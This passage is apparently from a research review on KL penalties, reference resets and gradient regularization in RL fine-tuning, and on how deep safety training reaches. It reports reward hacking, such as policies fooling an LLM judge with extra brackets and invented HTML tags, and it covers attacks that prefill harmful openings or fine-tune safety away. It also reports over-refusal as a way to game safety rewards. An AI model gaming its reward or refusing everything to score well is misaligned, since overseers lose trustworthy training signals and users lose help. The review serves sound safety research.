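*Scaling Up RL* (2025) had earlier proposed resets for a different reason. It trained reasoning models for unusually long periods and found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. Resetting the reference model let training continue. The KL term's dominance alone would not explain why resets work better than a smaller beta.

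Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a third account, coverage collapse, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best answer very rare even while the average reward rises. For example, a policy might give three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 in 10%, 80% and 10% of cases. The first update strengthens the second-best answer about 3.6 times as much as the best one because it is more common, and the best answer's share falls. A KL penalty doesn't help at first because its gradient is zero at the starting point. With frequent resets, a strong penalty can limit such losses in every round while still letting the policy change a lot over many rounds.

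Their theory assumes the reward is correct, so it explains how resets could reach a high reward sooner, but not why the gold reward was higher when the proxy rewards were about equal. The account of Ackermann and colleagues fits that result better, though both effects could be present.

Resets loosen the anchoring to the original model, since no round limits the policy's total distance from it. But if an exploit has already spread before a reset, it becomes part of the new reference model, and later rounds penalize the policy for abandoning it.

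The summarization results also somewhat weaken the case for explicit gradient regularization. Its best result with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was 58.4%, in the test of the sampling shortcut. The fixed KL penalty and the resets in the table both scored higher. The test used single runs to compare versions of the method, so the gap may partly reflect less tuning.

### Checkable and judged rewards

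On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained the same policies with two kinds of reward. A rule compared the final answer with the correct one, or a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored the solution from 1 to 5. The judge saw the correct answer too. Both versions added the same small rewards for formatting. The policies started at 3.0% and 37.5% accuracy, and training changed that to:

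| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to the larger policy and helped the smaller one when the rule scored answers, but when the judge scored them, it destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. Unregularized policies learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it might be a warning sign, but an exploit on a flat peak of the reward would not raise it.

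Gradient regularization recovered most of the loss, though the larger policy still finished 7.9 points below its result with the rule. Gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty is less certain than it looks, because the team did not tune the KL weight for these experiments and each figure for the larger policy comes from one run. The smaller policy's figures are averages of three runs.

Access to the correct answer did not protect this judge. Rentschler and Roberts had largely prevented a collapse by giving a judge the answers to 1% of the problems, but their judge estimated a probability instead of writing out a score, and that difference may matter. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that empty characters or garbled text easily fooled judges that write out their reasoning. Judges that return only a verdict were harder to fool this way, and one showed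 no hacking when it supplied the training reward.

The same experiments help explain why rule-based checkers are safer. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, and a model can hack a checker only by getting wrong answers accepted. The checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unusual format, but this wastes good answers rather than enabling hacking. Models used as judges recognized more of the correct answers but also accepted more wrong ones. Fine-tuning made these judges more accurate on a fixed test set, yet some of the fine-tuned judges were easier to hack during training.

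Rule-based rewards do not remove every problem. When Ackermann and colleagues trained on harder mathematics with a rule-based reward and no regularizer, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while accuracy on the easiest group rose. With gradient regularization, accuracy improved on both groups. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a more serious failure late in reasoning training, in which the training reward keeps rising while accuracy on validation problems collapses.

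### Why reasoning training often omits the KL penalty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest reason for dropping the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy in the range where a learned reward model is accurate. A rule that checks answers stays accurate when the policy's answers change, so rule-based rewards don't need that protection. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

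*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, adds that the policy diverged substantially even with the KL penalty, so running a reference model was not worth the compute. Neither argument shows that dropping the penalty is safe when the reward is faulty. Both teams rewarded correct final answers or code that passed tests, and the DAPO team chose rule-based rewards because reward models are prone to hacking.

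The benefit of removing the penalty is harder to measure. DAPO raised its score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 points, but its breakdown of that gain attributes none of it specifically to dropping the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more direct test by the Skywork-OR1 team. With a KL term, their policy drifted back towards the reference model and its competition score levelled off. The survey also lists two training recipes that kept the KL term and still produced substantial gains.

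These recipes still limit each update, but they don't limit the total change over many updates. The usual limit stops rewarding a token once its probability has grown by 20% within a batch, and DAPO raises this to 28%. A token with a probability of 0.1% could therefore reach 75% after 37 batches at the usual limit, or 27 at DAPO's.

Dropping the KL penalty has harmed some models trained on reasoning tasks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, removing the penalty improved reasoning but lowered scores on general benchmarks, apparently because the model forgot earlier knowledge. Gradient regularization might not prevent such forgetting, because its objective doesn't refer to the original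 model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, complicates the division between checkable and judged rewards. Its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, although language-model judges supplied part of the reward. One run lasted 2,300 steps, and performance was still improving at the end. However, this stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, while safety prompts appeared in the earlier stages, which used example answers and preference pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during reinforcement learning, so training without the penalty did not erase its earlier safety training, at least on that benchmark.

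### Rewards for safe behaviour

Safe replies to a dangerous request take many forms, so a learned reward model or a judge usually has to score them. The GSM8K results with a judge are therefore the closer comparison to safety training, but even they are optimistic because the judge was given the correct answer.

Developers could write a rule that rewards a policy for refusing a list of dangerous requests. The policy could satisfy this rule by refusing everything. Developers could add a second rule that checks whether the policy answers harmless requests, but that rule would not show whether the answers are good.

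Ackermann and colleagues did not train on a safety reward, so it is unknown whether unsafe exploits sit on sharp peaks. Excessive refusal may well not sit on one. A refusal remains a refusal under almost any rewording, so if the reward model overrates refusals, small changes to the policy would barely lower its score. Gradient regularization would then do little to move the policy away from excessive refusal.

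## Whether looser anchoring makes safety training deeper

If gradient regularization or another safeguard replaced the KL penalty, developers could let a policy move much farther from the reference model. This would deepen safety training only if the penalty is what keeps it shallow, and the evidence mostly suggests a different cause. Ordinary training almost never includes responses that begin harmfully, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from them. The penalty's weight probably matters only once developers add such responses to the training.

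### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model with their pretrained versions. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, and at every position measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had made a harmful opening unlikely, but after such an opening the chat model continued much as the pretrained model would have.

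A low rate of harmful answers can hide this. If the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 and the rest follows with probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.00009.

Changing the opening of a response is also an easy way to earn a safety reward. The Llama chat model began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the test prompts. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama model, which had received no safety training, begin with a short refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

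They liken this shortcut to reward hacking, but the safeguards in the earlier sections would not detect it. The reward model correctly gives these refusals high scores, so an ensemble or an uncertainty penalty has no error to correct.

### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight away. The other half, the training text included the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to break off and refuse. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the model went on to produce harmful content:

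| Harmful tokens supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the pretrained model also rose at later positions, so the training did reach deeper. In four tests of attacks that don't supply the opening of the response, success rates also fell, from 37–84% to 1–19%. Helpfulness declined slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

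Training on supervised examples produced this depth without anyone weakening a KL penalty. The training still anchored the model, because four fifths of the loss's weight went to reproducing the original model's answers to harmless instructions. Up to a constant, that part of the loss is the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, with the two distributions in the opposite order from RLHF's penalty. Qi and colleagues therefore kept the model close to the original on harmless prompts while letting it change on harmful ones.

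Their experiment leaves open whether further training on ordinary refusals would have worked as well. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, ran that comparison. They fine-tuned the same chat model on the same safety data in two ways, once with ordinary refusals and once with refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens. Both runs also included harmless instructions, and neither had a KL penalty. The rates of harmful completions were:

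| Harmful tokens supplied | Ordinary refusals | Refusals after a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 20.9% |

This is the most direct evidence that removing the KL penalty is not enough to make safety training deeper. Training on ordinary refusals without the penalty left the model unable to recover, while changing the examples largely fixed the problem. The comparison is limited because these were short supervised runs, and a long reinforcement-learning run could move the policy much farther.

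The recovery examples, which taught the model to recover at the start of a response, also only partly taught it to recover in the middle. When harmful text appeared at a random point inside a refusal, the model continued harmfully 18% to 34% of the time, depending on the length of that text. Lyu and colleagues reduced this to between 3% and 6% by training on such insertions, placed for each prompt where the model was most inclined to continue harmfully.

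### What the KL penalty charges for depth

The penalty's effect on depth follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the divergence of a whole response into contributions from its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text before token t. The average is over text that the policy writes, so a change at any position is weighted by how often the policy reaches it. If the policy begins a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a 5-nat change in what it does next adds 0.0005 nats to the total. At a beta of 0.1, that lowers the reward by 0.00005 points. The consequences described below are inferences from the objective that experiments have not yet tested directly.

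The penalty therefore does little to stop safety training from going deeper after a rare opening, but the incentive to learn is just as weak. If recovering is worth 8 points, the expected gain is 8/10,000, or 0.0008 points. The opening's rarity shrinks the expected gain and the expected penalty by the same factor, so it doesn't change which continuation the objective favours. In the running example, the best policy recovers 75% of the time at beta 1 and 0.5% at beta 5, whether the harmful opening is common or rare.

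In theory, then, a smaller beta makes the best policy deeper, but training has to find that policy from samples. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a harmful opening, and the model recovers after 0.1% of those openings. A recovery then occurs once in 10 million responses. A run that sampled a million responses to such prompts would produce about a hundred harmful openings and probably no recoveries. Training could reduce harm by making harmful openings still rarer, but that would leave even fewer chances to learn how to recover from one.

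The KL penalty does favor refusing early over recovering after a harmful opening. Suppose the reference model begins half its responses harmfully. Reducing that to one response in 10,000 adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Keeping the harmful openings and recovering from each one would add 2.5 nats, if each recovery took a 5-nat change. But once the policy has learned to refuse early, learning to recover as well adds only another 0.0005 nats.

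The calculation is different if training supplies the harmful opening and lets the policy continue from there. The policy then reaches that position every time, and the penalty charges the full 5 nats. That is what it costs to make a recovery certain when the reference model recovers 0.67% of the time. If recovering is worth 8 points, the best policy depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | Charge for making recovery certain | Recoveries under the best policy |
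|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 5 points | 95% |
| 2 | 10 points | 27% |
| 5 | 25 points | 3.3% |

A safeguard that allowed a smaller beta could make a real difference here, and so could a reference model already trained on recoveries. If that model recovers 20% of the time, the best policy at beta 2 recovers 93% of the time, with no change to the penalty.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, offer some support for the view that a KL penalty does not by itself force changes to be shallow. Their method repeatedly adjusts all the tokens of a draft response together, without changing the model's weights, aiming for a sample from the best policy under that penalty. The resulting responses diverged from the base model fairly evenly along their length. The method only approximates the best policy, since it takes a limited number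 of steps and treats words as continuous quantities.

### Predictable text and small gradients

Lyu and colleagues offer another explanation for shallowness: autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction a response has already taken. After "I cannot help with", even a pretrained model will usually complete the refusal. The later tokens of a training example are therefore easy to predict, and the model learns little from them. This explanation doesn't depend on how rarely the policy begins harmfully.

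The size of the effect depends on the token's probability. In supervised training, the loss for a token with probability p pushes on that token's score with strength 1 − p. The push is 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if that word has a probability of 2%, but only 0.01 for a later word that already has a probability of 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove that when late tokens are nearly certain and the total amount of training is limited, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both leave the model's late behaviour almost unchanged.

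Their measurements support only a milder version of this. In two pretrained Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5. At that value the push is still about half its maximum, and the bound in the proof no longer restricts the gradient. Predictability could contribute to shallow alignment, but its effect seems too weak to account for all of it.

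*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had similarly argued that training on sequences concentrates gradients on early tokens under any of the usual alignment methods. Young's account of a fading training signal is a related explanation. These theories bear on the KL penalty because they predict that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, will be shallow too.

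DPO does contain a beta, and there it might seem that a smaller value would force the later tokens to change. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, show how the gradient fades as the model learns to prefer the safe answer. If m is the number of nats by which training has widened the gap between the safe and the harmful answer, the gradient is proportional to

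$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}.$$

The gradient has dropped to 0.7% once m reaches 50 nats with beta at 0.1, or 500 nats with beta at 0.01. A smaller beta therefore requires a wider gap, but m is a sum over the whole answer, and the formula doesn't restrict which tokens contribute to it. Training can produce the entire gap by making the harmful answer's first token less and less likely.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this reading. Supervised training on recovery examples changed the model more, and more evenly across token positions, than DPO or a related method that trains only against harmful answers. Those two methods mainly changed the first tokens.

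Recovery examples should help under both explanations. They take the model to positions it would rarely reach by itself, and a refusal is so unexpected after a harmful opening that its first word produces a large gradient. The success of these examples doesn't settle which explanation is right, but neither explanation suggests that a weaker penalty would be enough.

### Reinforcement learning that reaches later tokens

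Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used harmful openings in reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models are easily misled by reasoning they didn't write. When a 32-billion-parameter model had to continue from the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning, its share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%.

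Their method, RECAP, starts some responses to harmful prompts with unsafe reasoning from another model. The policy continues from there, the reward depends on its final answer, and training updates only the tokens the policy wrote. To discourage excessive refusal, RECAP also starts some responses to harmless prompts with reasoning that leans towards refusing, which the policy has to overcome to earn a high reward.

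Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with DAPO, on which it builds, using the same 5,000 prompts. When the test supplied unsafe reasoning, RECAP improved the safety score by 24% over the other methods they tried. It also did better than DAPO on attacks that supplied no reasoning and refused fewer harmless requests, without losing mathematical ability. Neither objective includes a KL penalty, so its absence can't explain the difference, which probably comes from RECAP's harmful starting points. The calculation above suggests that whether RECAP would have worked with a KL penalty depends on beta.

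In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained sustained changes without supplying harmful openings. They first fine-tuned reasoning models on 100 examples of careful safety reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. During this second stage, a language model graded each response to a harmful prompt on four points: whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether any part of the response was harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the answer offered safe advice.

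The trained models diverged strongly from the base models throughout their responses to safety prompts but stayed close to them on general prompts, which is what developers would want from a larger divergence budget. This evidence differs somewhat from that of Qi and colleagues, who measured divergence on fixed harmful answers. A model that had only adopted a new style of reasoning about safety would also diverge at every position, whether or not it could recover from a harmful opening.

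Another test suggests that the change went beyond style. On a benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and a single reward for safe responses gave safe answers 98.8% of the time. Its reasoning met the benchmark's safety standard only 27.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% before training. With SAVeR², which includes explicit rewards for the reasoning, the figures were 98.9% for answers and 77.9% for reasoning.

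SAVeR² kept a light KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001 for models with up to 14 billion parameters and 0.01 for a model with 671 billion. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses so that their standard deviation is 1, so the penalty for a 5-nat change at one token is very small at either weight. Even with the heavier penalty, the largest model's reasoning score rose from 38% to 73%. Deep changes are evidently possible with a small KL penalty, though comparing models of such different sizes can't isolate the penalty's effect.

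The low divergence on general prompts had other causes besides the penalty. Sun and colleagues mixed mathematics, coding and other general tasks into the training and corrected the safety gradient whenever it conflicted with the gradient for those tasks. If g<sub>s</sub> is the safety gradient and g<sub>r</sub> the gradient for general reasoning, the correction is

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

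With g<sub>s</sub> = (1, −2) and g<sub>r</sub> = (0, 1), the second entry of the safety gradient would undo progress on reasoning, so the correction removes it and leaves (1, 0). This protects general ability without measuring distance from any reference model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the correction lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 93.1% to 90.6%. The protection was incomplete. Even with the correction, the model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 39.8% before safety training to 33.7% after.

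### Experiments with different penalty weights

No published experiment appears to have varied the weight of the KL penalty and measured how deep the resulting safety training went. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Safety Instincts*, where they varied the weight and measured how well the model resisted attacks. They had noticed that chat models are more confident when they refuse than when they give harmful answers, so they rewarded confidence, measured as the negative of the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

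Before this training, the model resisted 84.3% of attacks, averaged over 20 types. Training with different KL weights changed that to:

| KL weight | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% |

The strongest KL penalty held safety training back: 6.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.9% at a weight of 0.001. Weakening the penalty further cut successful attacks to 0.3%, but the model's score dropped by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and by 3.7 on coding. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to patterns of refusal. That would be a form of reward hacking, because a model that confidently refused everything would earn a high reward, even though a confident model isn't necessarily safe or useful.

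The experiment supports the idea that a better safeguard could allow more safety training, although most of the benefit came well before the penalty reached zero. It can't show whether that training was deeper, because a model might resist more attacks either by recovering after a bad start or by becoming even more likely to start with a refusal. The reference model had also already received safety training, so weakening the penalty here let the trained model move further from a fairly safe model.

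A direct test would supply the same harmful openings during training at several values of beta. It would then measure recovery rates and divergence at each position, and a gold reward on ordinary prompts.

### When closeness keeps a model safe

Companies and users often fine-tune chat models for their own purposes after safety training, and staying close to the safe model is then an advantage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

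They therefore tried anchoring those tokens more tightly to the safe model. Their loss for token t is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big),$$

where π<sub>aligned</sub> is the safe model and β<sub>t</sub> sets how firmly the loss holds each position. They derive it from reinforcement learning with a separate KL weight for every token. At first it behaves like ordinary fine-tuning, but its gradient fades as a token becomes likelier than it was under the safe model. When a token has become ten times as likely, the gradient keeps 2% of its usual strength if β<sub>t</sub> is 2 and 89% if β<sub>t</sub> is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the rest.

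The table gives the rate of harmful answers after Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned from four kinds of data:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tight anchoring of the first five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The model still learned the harmless tasks, though not always as well. Its summary score was 50.1 instead of 51.7, and its math accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

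*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tests a KL penalty that anchors every token equally during fine-tuning in which a model picks up unwanted traits from another model's outputs. Without the penalty, 29.6% of the fine-tuned model's responses were misaligned. A KL weight of 1 reduced this to 20.1%, and a weight of 5 reduced it to 3.6% but lowered accuracy on the intended task by 12.3 points. A narrower penalty, which acted only when the model's internal activity drifted too far in the direction of the unwanted trait, reduced misalignment to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.

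These results are compatible with using a looser KL penalty during safety training, because the penalty ties the policy to a different model at each stage. During safety training that model may not yet be safe, whereas in later fine-tuning it is the finished safe model. A developer could therefore loosen the penalty for safety training and tighten it afterwards.

However, deeper safety training would leave more to protect. Qi and colleagues' constraint strongly limits changes to the first five tokens of a response but only weakly limits changes to the rest, which suits a model whose safety depends mostly on how its responses begin. A model that has learned to recover after 40 harmful tokens might lose that ability under the same constraint. Their model trained on recoveries kept more of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety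 training.

### Anchoring that varies by token or prompt

A single beta applies to every prompt and every token, which seems poorly suited to safety training. Qi and colleagues varied the anchoring by prompt when they taught recovery and by position when they protected the safe model. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) instead varied the training signal across the vocabulary. They made a teacher that refused everything by adding a "refusal direction" to a chat model's internal activity. They then trained the original model on 100 harmful prompts to match the teacher's probabilities, but only for 50 tokens typical of refusals.

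With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while general ability held steady. With Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only slightly, from 3.8% to 3.5%. The loss contains no KL penalty towards the original model, so the limited side effects must come from how little of the output the loss targets. The tests used harmful requests without partly written answers, so they measured safety but not how deep the safety training goes.

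The same team also tested W-DOOR, Zhao and colleagues' most elaborate method, which combines recovery examples with training against harmful answers and puts extra weight on the tokens that matter most for refusing. W-DOOR lowered the average general-ability score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 71.7 to 48.0, mostly through losses in mathematics and coding. A competing team's version of a method may not be its best, but the result suggests that training aimed at later tokens can badly damage a model's other abilities.

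Safety training may also not need to change every later token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it responds. The trained model diverges from the base model throughout that assessment, then diverges less once it has decided, because the decision largely determines the response. Relying on one early decision may be risky, though, because in Lyu and colleagues' insertion tests, harmful text in the middle of a refusal could still redirect many models.

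Developers could apply the same idea to the KL penalty by lowering its weight only for responses that training starts with a harmful opening. In the example with a 5-nat recovery, lowering beta from 2 to 0.5 for these responses would raise the recovery rate under the best policy from 27% to nearly 100%. Beta would stay at 2 on ordinary prompts, where the stronger penalty would still limit exploits.

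The smaller weight would still let the policy exploit reward errors after those openings. The policy might also learn to break off harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, and a reward model that overrates refusals would encourage this. One way to counter it is to train on harmless prompts paired with refusal-leaning reasoning, as RECAP does.
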